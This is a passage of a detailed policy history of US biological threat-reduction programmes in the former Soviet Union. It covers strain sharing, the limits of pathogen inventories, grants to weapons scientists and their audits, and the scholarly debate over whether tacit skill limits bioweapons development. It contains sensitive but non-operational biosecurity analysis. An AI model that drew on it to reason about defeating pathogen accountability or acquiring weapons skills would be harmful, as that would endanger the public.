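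Sharing strains was the most contentious step. The Pentagon received strains from Georgia and Azerbaijan under one-way agreements. The Federal Select Agent Program must also approve every shipment of a listed pathogen into the United States in advance (Shelby, Cartagena and colleagues, 2015, *Transfer of select agents and toxins*). The samples were useful to scientists because strains found in only one region can help explain how a disease spreads across borders and how people become immune to it. Sharing them also lets a second laboratory check the first one's results.

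By 2007, however, these strain transfers were causing delays and raising suspicion about BTRP's purpose, which Russia later turned into public accusations. The National Research Council advised American scientists to study strains in the region with local colleagues instead, and recommended publishing the genetic sequences. Sharing sequences avoids shipping live cultures but does not remove the risk entirely. The National Academies noted that by 2020 competent molecular biologists could construct some infectious pathogens from sequence information alone.

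### Why accounting works for plutonium

A country that ships a strain abroad can keep the original, so a transfer need not reduce its collection. Shipping plutonium does reduce a country's stock by the amount sent, and nuclear inspectors rely on this.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. To check that none is missing, they draw up a balance for each site over a set period:

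material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should end the year with 90. If inspectors measure only 82, the plant cannot account for 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb. Measurements contain errors, particularly at plants that process plutonium in liquid or powder form, so small differences are normal. The calculation is still useful because plutonium does not reproduce. Anyone who takes some leaves less behind, and making more requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from spent fuel.

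The same calculation fails for a living organism. Georgia's 2018 audit counted 1,461 vials of anthrax bacteria. If an employee had secretly grown a fresh culture from one of them and put the vial back, the auditors would still have counted 1,461, even though a second, unrecorded stock existed. There is no equivalent of 8 kilograms either, since a skilled thief could grow the rest from a sample too small for an audit to notice.

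Inventories also miss pathogens that were never in a collection. In 2017, Georgian staff looking for natural sources of disease tested 1,030 soil samples, 1,365 rodents, hundreds of ticks and other parasites, and a smaller number of food and clinical samples, and confirmed 18 cultures of especially dangerous pathogens. Someone planning an attack could also search for pathogens in nature, but a laboratory culture is more attractive because it has already been identified and purified. A person who digs up soil must do both and may end up with a harmless strain. Guarding collections therefore makes an attack harder but does not remove every source of pathogens.

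In 2007, the National Research Council similarly considered secure storage important but not enough to stop a determined group. It also noted that "accountability" for biological materials was replacing "control" as an objective.

### What an inventory can still do

An inventory is most useful for recording who had access. Investigators can use a database and a log to find out who handled a strain, when, and where it went next. In 2017, for example, Georgia's repository issued 59 anthrax strains and 13 tularaemia strains to the centre's molecular epidemiology laboratory. If one of those strains turned up somewhere it should not be, investigators would have a short list of people to question. The record would not prove that any of those people had copied the strain, but it gives staff who might consider theft some reason to expect detection.

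An inventory also gives a ministry a single list of the strains in its stations, which it might not have had before consolidation. Scientists can then sequence the collection, and the Pentagon has paid for this at the Georgian repository. Comparing later samples with the sequences could help investigators tell whether an outbreak strain matches one in the freezers. But the National Academies noted in 2020 that existing tools are often too coarse to establish whether a pathogen evolved in nature or was altered in a laboratory.

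Finally, a list lets a government decide what to destroy. In 2002 the G8 asked countries to minimise their holdings of dangerous pathogens, and a ministry needs to know which strains it has, and how many copies of each, to do that sensibly. In 2018 Georgia's plague collection held more than five vials per strain, and its anthrax collection about two and a half. Some copies are necessary backups, but others may be unnecessary. Destroying those leaves staff fewer vials to guard, but it does not remove copies that someone has already made from them or that another laboratory holds.

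Large stocks of weapons agent are closer to plutonium in being hard to replace, because making tons of anthrax would take a factory. BTRP destroyed the anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Even for this stock, the amount is known only roughly. The National Research Council gives it as 150 tons, while *Detecting and Deterring Biological Threats, Then and Now* (Chaney 2021), a Defense Threat Reduction Agency article, gives more than 12 tons.

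### The National Research Council's verdict in 2007

Congress had asked for the 2007 study in that year's defence authorisation act. The committee's overall verdict on BTRP was favourable, and its first recommendation was strong and sustained support. It credited the programme, at least in part, with opening dozens of institutes that had previously excluded foreigners, moving hundreds of senior specialists into civilian work and improving the security of strain collections. Members based much of this assessment on what they had seen in the region over the previous decade. They did not analyse the programme's finances in detail and conceded that its existing measures, such as publication and patent counts, did not show whether it had made outbreaks or terrorism less likely.

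The committee mainly criticised the United States for running BTRP as an aid programme. Officials designed most activities in the United States and then tried to persuade partner governments to accept them, with varying success once American money was due to end. The committee wanted partners to help choose and design projects from the start. Nearly 75 per cent of the money for joint research went to American organisations, which did little to build enthusiasm abroad. An American scientific adviser to BTRP defended the spending, saying that many institutes had to begin without modern equipment, trained staff or safety programmes, and that costs on the American side would fall as the institutes caught up.

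The committee's most unusual proposal was that the United States consider keeping part-ownership of the containment level 3 laboratories indefinitely. It feared that an irresponsible future government might take over a laboratory and use it for the work BTRP was trying to prevent. Part-ownership would give the United States a say in how each laboratory was used and a financial reason to check beforehand that the host country needed one. The committee acknowledged the objection that a determined government could do dangerous work in a less safe building anyway.

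Georgia's laboratory, by contrast, became Georgian property. The US Army kept no share of the building but planned to place a small research unit there as a tenant. The unit would see some of the work around it but would lack an owner's right to stop it. An Army officer told Soares that "we do not run other governments' laboratories". Part-ownership might have protected better against misuse, but it would also have made it harder to present the laboratory as a Georgian institution.

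The committee also thought BTRP was spending too much on buildings relative to people. The Pentagon expected to put about 90 per cent of future funds into laboratory security and the reporting network. Members wanted a larger share for joint research, arguing that regular contact between scientists gives clues about intentions that physical security and inventories cannot. The weakness of pathogen accounting supports this argument, because people authorised to handle a strain are best placed to copy it unnoticed. It is much harder to establish whether a visiting colleague would notice them, and the committee relied on its own judgement rather than a test.

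### The end of the work in Russia

Russia had the largest share of the former Soviet biological complex, yet BTRP's work there shrank as it grew elsewhere. According to the National Academies, the eight pilot projects that became BTRP were based at two major centres, Vector in Siberia and the State Research Center for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk. Other institutes joined after a conference in Kirov. By 2007 BTRP was finishing security upgrades and biosafety programmes at six sites, including Vector and Obolensk.

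The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2002) reported that a dispute over Russia's chemical and biological weapons declarations had virtually suspended Cooperative Threat Reduction twice in 2002. The Pentagon also feared that Russia would misuse the results of joint research on dangerous pathogens. The National Research Council knew of no sign that Russia had done so, but found that reviews of research proposals had taken many months and sometimes years.

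Russian officials distrusted the Pentagon's motives, and one Russian project manager told the committee that the Americans did not listen to suggestions. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) acknowledges that the American organisations that supplied most of the money largely set the priorities. In March 2007, a Russian government spokesman said that the work of moving weapons scientists into peaceful jobs was complete, and that cooperation should now help institutes support themselves and sell what they developed.

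The Pentagon decided to withdraw from most of its biological work in Russia, citing Russian policies it found unacceptable and its lack of access to places where it believed Russia stored dangerous pathogens. For fiscal year 2008 it allocated about $5.2 million to joint research on smallpox vaccines and drugs, and planned to request nothing after that except possibly for more smallpox work.

The council's committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. Many former weapons scientists in Russia still faced uncertain futures, and the committee thought that staying away and guessing what happened inside the institutes also carried considerable risks. It proposed competitive research grants, with Russia sharing the costs. The grants could go through other American agencies and non-governmental organisations, which would avoid the need for a new agreement with reluctant ministries.

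The umbrella agreement for Cooperative Threat Reduction, the legal basis for the Pentagon's other work in Russia, expired in June 2013. Nikitin and Woolf report that many projects then wound down, although a separate protocol allowed some nuclear security work to continue. The expiry had less effect on biological work, because the Pentagon had planned to end almost all of it years earlier. The upgraded institutes kept their security improvements, but the Pentagon had lost most of its regular contact with their staff.

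## From employing weapons scientists to training life scientists (2002–2014)

Locks and inventories could secure pathogens but not the skills of the scientists who worked with them. The United States and its partners at first addressed this with research grants, mainly through the ISTC in Moscow and its sister centre in Ukraine. The grants were meant to keep scientists from selling their knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

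Donors routed money through the ISTC in Moscow partly because it could pay scientists tax-free. According to the National Academies, they insisted on tax-free payment so that the Russian government could not keep a share. Life scientists who qualified as former weaponeers worked on laboratory safety, basic research into infectious diseases, and drugs and diagnostic tests for local diseases. In its first 20 years the centre engaged more than 70,000 people at over 760 institutes across all weapons fields.

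Several American departments, including State, Agriculture and Defense, also ran their own programmes at biological institutes. The Pentagon's BTRP paired American scientists with colleagues at former Soviet institutes for joint research. In March 2007 a Georgian deputy health minister told the National Research Council that 8 per cent of the country's biology researchers took part in BTRP activities. Many of them had probably never worked on weapons.

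### From a list of weaponeers to every life scientist

The early programmes had a finite target, since a limited number of people had worked on Soviet weapons. Donors could hope to reach most of them and then stop. The State Department had a procedure for ending its support, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit of a similar programme at the Energy Department. State assessed each institute it supported on criteria such as whether it paid salaries regularly and attracted other funding, and "graduated" those that no longer needed help.

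Over time, officials worried less about the original danger, a mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, judged that few had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. By 2007 the Energy Department thought the threat of mass migration had subsided and was more concerned that hostile states would recruit particular individuals.

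Scientists could also leak knowledge without emigrating, by passing on information while travelling or over the internet. In a review of the Moscow centre, the National Academies pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets, could do serious damage. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies also warned of "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned weapons-related skills at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

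Concern about terrorism widened the focus of threat reduction further. The National Research Council cited a few grams of high-quality anthrax spores in a subway system and foot-and-mouth virus in a stockyard as examples of a modern attack. Either would need far fewer people than the Soviet programme employed. Many more people might be able to help with such an attack than had ever worked for Biopreparat, although analysts disagree about how much a lack of skill limits attackers.

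The State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program, which began in 2006, worked in South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where most scientists had never worked on weapons. It first concentrated on the physical security of pathogens, safer laboratory procedures and better ways of fighting infectious disease. BTRP moved in a similar direction under the Obama administration, putting less emphasis on redirecting former weapons scientists and more on diagnosis and disease surveillance. It also invited joint research proposals from American and foreign universities and added influenza to the agents its partners could study.

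The wider target made it harder to say when the work would be finished. Donors could estimate what share of the Soviet weapons workforce they had reached, but nobody had a comparable list of life scientists with relevant skills, and universities were training more of them every year.

### Standards, education and codes of conduct

A grant makes less sense for a microbiologist in Jakarta with a steady job than for a weapons scientist who has lost a salary, so the newer programmes relied more on training and partnerships.

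Much of the training concerned laboratory risk management, in which staff work out what could go wrong with each procedure, choose precautions to match, and check that people follow them. One widely used guide was the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, whose third edition appeared in 2004. According to *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2019), the manual stressed continuous on-the-job training, included a safety checklist and introduced the idea of protecting microbes from theft. It also encouraged governments to write national codes of practice. A formal international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories, ISO 35001, took much longer and was expected to be published in late 2019.

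Visitors can check whether a laboratory meets standards, but standards mainly prevent accidents and theft and have little effect on what a trained scientist does with the same skills elsewhere. Dual-use education tries to address this by teaching scientists how others could use their work for hostile purposes and what the BWC forbids. *Reducing Biological Risks to Security* (2009), drawn up by a group of American specialists and published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that such education was needed because many people in industry and universities did not fully appreciate the risks of their own work.

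BTRP and related programmes had already offered some training in responsible conduct at Biopreparat's old weapons institutes, covering good laboratory and manufacturing practice, animal welfare and research ethics. The National Research Council committee had the impression that this training encouraged a culture of greater responsibility, but it had not measured the effect.

After talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001, the members of the BWC agreed in 2002 to hold a programme of meetings on five topics, including criminal laws, the security of pathogens, and the content and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists. Governments agreed to discuss the topics and promote "common understanding and effective action", but none was obliged to adopt a code. A code may help an honest scientist decide when to report a colleague, but someone who already intends harm can ignore it.

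Like partner governments in the former Soviet Union, most developing countries worried mainly about natural outbreaks. The American specialists noted in 2009 that these countries did not want counter-bioterrorism projects to take resources from public health and farming. American strategy moved closer to this view that year by treating natural and deliberate outbreaks together. This made cooperation easier for other countries to accept, but made it harder to say how much of a course on diagnosing influenza counted as nonproliferation.

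### Asking Russian scientists whether they would leave

While the newer programmes were taking shape, two researchers surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to find out whether the original grants had worked. They were Deborah Yarsike Ball, a national security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a February 2005 conference paper, they wrote that before their survey they had seen no evidence that the assistance programmes were effective.

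The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a talk Ball gave in December 2004, describes the survey's design. The respondents worked at 20 institutes across Russia. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied. The researchers asked the respondents whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work.

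About 21 per cent of all respondents said they would consider such a move. The figure was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants (roughly 36 of 300) and 25 per cent among the rest (75 of 300), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups together average 18.5 per cent, so the researchers probably weighted the overall figure to allow for the many grant-holders in their sample. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) judged the programmes a success overall but told policymakers to address the fifth of scientists who might still go.

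The gap may partly reflect who gets a grant. Western funders tend to choose researchers with good prospects and foreign contacts, who may have less reason to take a job in North Korea anyway. Ball and Gerber found that Russian grants, which also go to successful researchers, did not reduce scientists' willingness to leave, so success alone probably does not explain the difference. Existing ties to Western colleagues still might. The fairest comparison would be with scientists who also applied for Western grants but were turned down. There were only about 70 of them, however, and Ball's talk grouped them with people who had never applied.

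Telling an interviewer that one would consider a job is also very different from taking it, and grant-holders may have guessed which answer their sponsors preferred. The State Department's science-centre programme paid for the survey, and Ball's laboratory took part in the Energy Department's grant programme. The sample excluded the core of the nuclear weapons complex because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. The researchers questioned people only once, after the grants had begun, so they could not compare anyone's views before and after.

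Even so, this is the best evidence that the grants worked, because it compares recipients with non-recipients, which Ball believed no earlier study had done systematically. It supports the view that Western grants made scientists somewhat less open to working for hostile states. But about one grant-holder in eight was still open to it, and the National Academies had warned that one or two people could be enough.

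The survey is also somewhat relevant to the move to a wider group of scientists. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to leave than others, and older scientists were less willing than younger ones. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same respondents, reports that most norms of social responsibility were common but far from universal, and that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views. That is a reason to teach younger scientists about dual-use research, though the survey did not address whether such teaching would change their behaviour.

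### The audit of payments to scientists

The Energy Department began Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 to supplement the salaries of former Soviet weapons scientists in the short term and help create private-sector jobs for them in the long term. Most of the programme's projects were in Russia, and most of those involved nuclear specialists, but it also funded biological institutes. By April 2007 the department reported that the programme had supported more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 jobs.

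GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and could obtain or reconstruct payment records for 97. For those 97, it counted the people who had claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction and the people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

| People paid on the 97 projects | Number | Share of people | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,453 | 100% | $25.1 million |
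| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million |

The money was somewhat better targeted than the headcount suggests, since people who claimed weapons experience received about $5,000 each on average and the others about $2,900. But 58 of the 97 projects fell short of the department's guidance, which required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience. After an earlier GAO review in 1999, Congress had also barred the programme from paying scientists who had never worked on weapons.

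Some of the clearest failures were in biology. An official at an American national laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms under stress supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the institute in July 2007, the Russian project leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the Energy Department cancelled the project that month. Another project, to find useful biological compounds, listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. GAO found no sign in the files that anyone had checked the people added later.

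It was hard to confirm or rule out that a participant had weapons experience. Participants declared their own experience, which the institute's director and then the ministry in charge certified. ISTC officials said the Russian government refused to provide scientists' résumés, and three American laboratory officials said Russian law forbade them to ask about participants' backgrounds. Some people with weapons experience may therefore not have disclosed it. In 2005 Pentagon auditors found that 90 per cent of participants in a project on biological contamination detectors had no weapons experience. The American laboratory running the project disputed this, saying participants were under orders not to discuss their past. GAO replied that the Russian project leader and others on the project had been free to declare weapons experience to the organisation that paid them.

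GAO chose the projects it reviewed by judgement, not at random, so the 54 per cent may not hold for the whole programme. The finding does show that the department could not say how many weapons scientists it had reached. The headline total of 16,770 included people with and without weapons experience.

The jobs figure was no more reliable. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time, and GAO could not confirm many of them. The department also based its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 at-risk experts across the former Soviet Union, though by 2006 it acknowledged that the number had fallen to about 35,000. It was also funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help, and it had expanded into Iraq and Libya. In Libya, 97 per cent of the money spent by May 2007 went to management and oversight at American national laboratories.

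The reaction in Congress was hostile. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2008) reported that Representative John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Energy officials agreed that the programme needed better records of scientists' backgrounds and better counts of jobs, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). They rejected GAO's call to reassess whether the programme was still necessary, saying they had already done so, but GAO considered those reviews out of date.

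### Was the contact worth the money?

Defenders of paid cooperation always had arguments for it besides the number of weapons scientists who took part. The National Research Council's committee thought that regular contact might change scientists' intentions as well as reveal them, though only "one scientist at a time". On this view, younger scientists were worth supporting too. Senior officials at Lawrence Livermore told GAO that a scientist's age and past should not determine eligibility, because weapons skills can pass from one generation to the next.

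A senior Russian research manager told the council's committee that American programmes had kept thousands of scientists, particularly young ones, in research. Defenders could count this as a success, since those scientists were in regular contact with foreign colleagues. GAO saw it as a problem, because officials at 10 nuclear and biological institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit young staff and keep their facilities running. The original programme was meant to reduce the risk from Soviet-era experts, not to sustain their institutes.

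Critics also objected, with good reason, that no one had measured how many scientists were willing to sell their skills before the grants began, and that few people had compared recipients with non-recipients. A programme that counts only the people it pays will report progress even if none of them was ever likely to leave. Ball and Gerber's comparison addresses part of this objection, but it covers only what scientists said they would do.

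The charge that grants subsidised secretive institutes is harder to settle. The Energy Department did not require people with new commercial jobs to leave their old institutes, so some could have continued research with weapons applications. The main military biological laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, although some newly retired military specialists joined BTRP projects. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for the former Biopreparat sites, where foreigners worked alongside the people they were funding, and weak where donors could not check who was on the payroll and learned little from the contact they were paying for.

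Russia's economic recovery weakened the original case for the grants. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and Russian scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. The Russian government later withdrew its support for the ISTC, and in 2014 the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan's capital. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* attributes the scientists' failure to save it partly to the growing influence of the security services and partly to the commercial success of Russia's nuclear industry. The Ukrainian centre stayed open.

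## How much does know-how limit biological weapons? The dispute and its evidence

Paying weapons scientists to stay in civilian work made sense only if their skills were hard to find elsewhere. If any competent biologist with the right papers and equipment could make a weapon, keeping a few thousand Biopreparat veterans employed would prevent very few attacks. Analysts have argued over this for more than two decades, and the answer affects how threat reduction programmes should divide their spending between people and locks, inventories and controls on information.

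### The case that skill is the main barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, argued in the journal article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a weapons programme can gather all the information and experts it needs and still fail. She expanded the argument in a 2015 book of the same title, drawing on interviews with scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American programmes. Kathleen Vogel reached similar conclusions in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* and in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal on intelligence.

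They argue that the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, whereas pathogens occur in nature and companies sell the equipment for growing them to civilian customers. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts apply the nuclear model to biology, notice that the materials are easy to get, and wrongly conclude that the weapons are easy to make. She thinks the difficulty comes after getting the materials, because living organisms evolve and respond to small differences in handling and surroundings.

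The next premise is that written instructions do not convey the required skill. Ouagrham-Gormley follows the sociologist Harry Collins and distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. Scientists could put the first kind into words, but they usually need direct contact with a learner to notice it and pass it on. The second kind is hard to explain, and newcomers acquire it only by working with experienced people for a long time.

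Her main example is a dispute over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended against publishing them in full, because terrorists might repeat the work. In a set of reviews of the book in *H-Diplo*, published with the author's reply (Eden, Egert and colleagues 2016), Philip Egert notes that one study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. It depended on a large team working in one place, whose skills an eight-page article could not capture.

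Vogel makes the same point about a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York State made polio virus from commercially available materials. Members of Congress were alarmed at how easy it seemed. Vogel found that the team had succeeded only after developing hands-on skill in one part of the work. People without that experience failed to repeat the experiment, even with free access to the materials and written protocols.

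A third premise is that weapons work requires skills that civilian biology does not teach and that differ between pathogens. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, she recounts that veterans of the American programme needed about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons, even though the programme had recruited from leading universities. Experience with anthrax helps little with plague, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to another has to start almost from scratch.

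Finally, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organisation determines whether a programme can use the skills it has. This depends on internal factors, such as how managers divide the work and whether scientists trust each other, and on external ones, including money, political support and foreign help. The American programme let its scientists talk to colleagues in universities, industry and allied armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). However, it was repeatedly reorganised and given low priority, and after nearly three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited military needs. Soviet scientists had far more money, but some falsified results to avoid punishment for slow progress. Iraq picked staff for their loyalty, and the director of South Africa's programme diverted its resources for personal gain.

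If these premises hold, covert programmes and terrorist groups are at a particular disadvantage, because secrecy stops people from sharing what they learn. The Biological Weapons Convention would also hinder weapons programmes even without inspectors, because it forces them to work in secret.

### The case that the barrier is falling

The opposing view has been common among American security officials. Vogel calls it the "biotech revolution" model and describes how Gerald Epstein, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, presented it at a London workshop in 2012. Its supporters expect "deskilling", in which biological techniques that once took years to learn become automated and routine. They argue that as information, equipment and trained people spread to more countries, and to students and amateurs, more people become able to cause harm even if no one's intentions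 change.

The US National Security Council predicted in its 2009 biological strategy that barriers of expertise and cost would continue to decline. In 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that access to the most dangerous technologies was no longer limited to a few states. Daniel Gerstein, a former Homeland Security official, wrote in 2015 that the world was "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

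Some supporters of this view also worry about simpler attacks than those the Soviet military planned. In 2007 the National Research Council judged that terrorists with limited scientific training could bring common infectious agents into crowded buildings without great difficulty. It cited plans for bioterrorism found in al-Qaeda training camps, makeshift laboratories for the poison ricin near Chechnya, and an alleged attempt to close a Moscow poultry market by introducing infected birds. The council reported no casualties from any of these, so they are better evidence of intent than of ability.

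Vogel prefers a "biotech evolution" model, which the sociologist Paul Martin presented at the same workshop. Researchers who had followed commercial biotechnology products for 20 or 30 years found that successful innovations typically took about 35 years to mature. Even well-equipped laboratories needed many specialists. The J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, spent several years constructing the small bacterial genome it reported in 2008, with ten researchers and three outside companies involved.

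These examples show that a task is hard the first time, but not that it stays hard. Deskilling concerns how a task's difficulty changes over time, and work that only a leading team could do in 2002 might be ordinary by 2020. The National Academies' 2020 judgement about building pathogens from genetic sequences suggests that some deskilling has occurred. But it concerned competent molecular biologists, not novices, so it does not show that skill is no longer needed.

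Experts' opinions are a poor guide on this question because scientists tend to overlook their own tacit skills. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian weapons veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. According to Hear This Idea, he first said it would be easy, but after she asked him to describe each stage, he decided it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. Her method may have encouraged this, since going through a process step by step draws attention to what could go wrong.

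### What counts as a weapon

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, agrees with much of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument but complains in Eden and colleagues that she never says clearly when a programme has succeeded. An army wants a weapon that hits its target, works predictably and spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of this. Hymans points to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he says might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. The Soviet military was then still years from having the battlefield weapon it wanted.

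Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she defines an effective weapon as one that causes mass casualties when delivered, not just local contamination. By this definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not. She does not count the Sverdlovsk release because the agent was still under development and an agent alone is not a weapon. She also excludes the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984, because their attack was crude and local.

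Her definition makes sense for comparing state programmes, but it leaves out the attacks a small group is most likely to manage. It also does not fully answer Hymans's point that an unfinished agent could have killed a great many people. Her evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that reliable mass-casualty weapons are hard to make than to any claim about smaller or cruder attacks.

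### Transfers between Soviet plants

The Soviet Union regularly had to move weapons work from one institute to another, which makes it a good test of whether documents are enough to transfer that work. Vector, the Siberian institute that later took part in BTRP's pilot projects, opened in the 1970s with accomplished virologists from nearby Novosibirsk and a well-known smallpox expert as director. According to Hear This Idea, its staff still took about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists at another institute.

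When the authorities transferred anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, they moved core specialists there, which also suggests that production depended on know-how. Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon, because much of the necessary skill lay in the experience of the people who had worked there.

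This is strong evidence against the idea that documents are enough. The Soviet institutes had official support and trained staff, and still needed experienced people to teach them. The case is weaker evidence of how difficult the work was, because Soviet leaders obstructed the exchange of skills between institutes to protect the programme's secrecy. The Arms Control Association reports that these leaders allowed small groups of specialists to help only when a project required it. Ouagrham-Gormley also acknowledges that nobody knows how long Vector would have taken without its tutors. Vector's progress shows that a state can pass these skills on within a few years if it has people to teach them, which is the risk the brain-drain programmes were meant to reduce.

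Those who believe the barrier is falling can object that most of this happened before modern biotechnology. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the Soviet programme spent its last two decades and enormous sums trying and failing to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, doubts that we can learn much about genetic engineering from this failure, because the programme had so many other problems that he wondered how it produced anything useful.

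### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Before that, it had spent several years trying to make and spread biological agents but caused no known deaths with them. The cult had money, university-trained scientists, its own premises and years of relative freedom from police attention. Its failure suggests that access to materials and publications is not enough.

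In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig and colleagues examined why the cult's biological weapons programme failed, partly through interviews with imprisoned members. They found that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack had suggested. The cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and pay for weapons projects but distorted how members developed them and judged their progress. The police put remarkably little pressure on the cult, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted the work. Egert adds that the group lost skills when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

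The two programmes shared a leader, a budget and a need for secrecy, so poor management alone cannot explain why only one produced a working weapon. The contrast therefore supports the claim that biology requires special skills more strongly than the claim that organisation is decisive. The result may also have depended on a few individuals. The head of the biological work had trained mainly on viruses, while the cult's main efforts involved bacteria and their toxins. A better-suited recruit might have made a difference, so the failure should not be too reassuring. The chemical programme also had serious failures before it succeeded.

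Ouagrham-Gormley notes that Aum operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do, and that groups on the run would probably find the work harder. Many might never try. Egert points out that a group that can get explosives has little reason to spend years on a biological weapon that may not work. The rarity of biological attacks is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of interest as well as a lack of ability.

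### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters posted in the United States in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had prepared and sent them alone. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

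A National Academies committee reviewed the scientific part of the investigation at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish definitively where the anthrax came from. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the time or particular skills the sender had needed. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history therefore does not directly show how much know-how limits biological weapons.

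If the FBI was right, the case partly supports both sides. The attacker would have been an insider with rare experience, since Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years and had authorised access to the bacteria. This fits the view that skill is scarce. But he would have acted without the team that Ouagrham-Gormley considers important, which is close to what Gerstein feared. Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that letters that killed five people fall outside her definition of a weapon.

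If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, nobody knows how much training the sender had, and the case is weak evidence about the skill required. Either way, a single attack cannot show whether that requirement is falling. It does show that a small quantity of a dangerous agent can cause deaths and great disruption without meeting a military standard. If Ivins was the sender, the case is also an example of the insider threat, which inventories and locked stores guard against poorly.

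### What each view implies for policy

If skill is the main barrier, governments can do most by paying attention to the people who have it. That is a reason to give former weapons scientists grants and stay in regular contact with them, though Ouagrham-Gormley would want close oversight to avoid keeping a weapons team together under another name. It is also a reason for inspections and police action early in a suspected programme, when disruption could make a group lose skills it has only begun to build. Aum's difficulties under light police pressure are some evidence for this. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore favours adding a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, even though inspectors would not find everything.

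She also wants officials to stop describing biological weapons as easy to make. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had become interested in them because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to produce. Montgomery suggested instead that it might be better to let hostile groups waste their time on weapons that would not work. Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, arguing that biological weapons are difficult but not impossible to make, and that a group left alone would have the stability it needs to learn.

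If the skill argument is right and people learn mainly by working together, the training courses and joint research that BTRP pays for might spread scarce skills. The National Research Council acknowledged in 2007 that someone might misuse the capabilities BTRP had improved, but judged that the benefits of fighting infectious disease outweighed the risk. Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that civilian expertise does not easily become weapons expertise makes the risk of misuse less worrying, but the concern grows if deskilling is narrowing the gap between the two.

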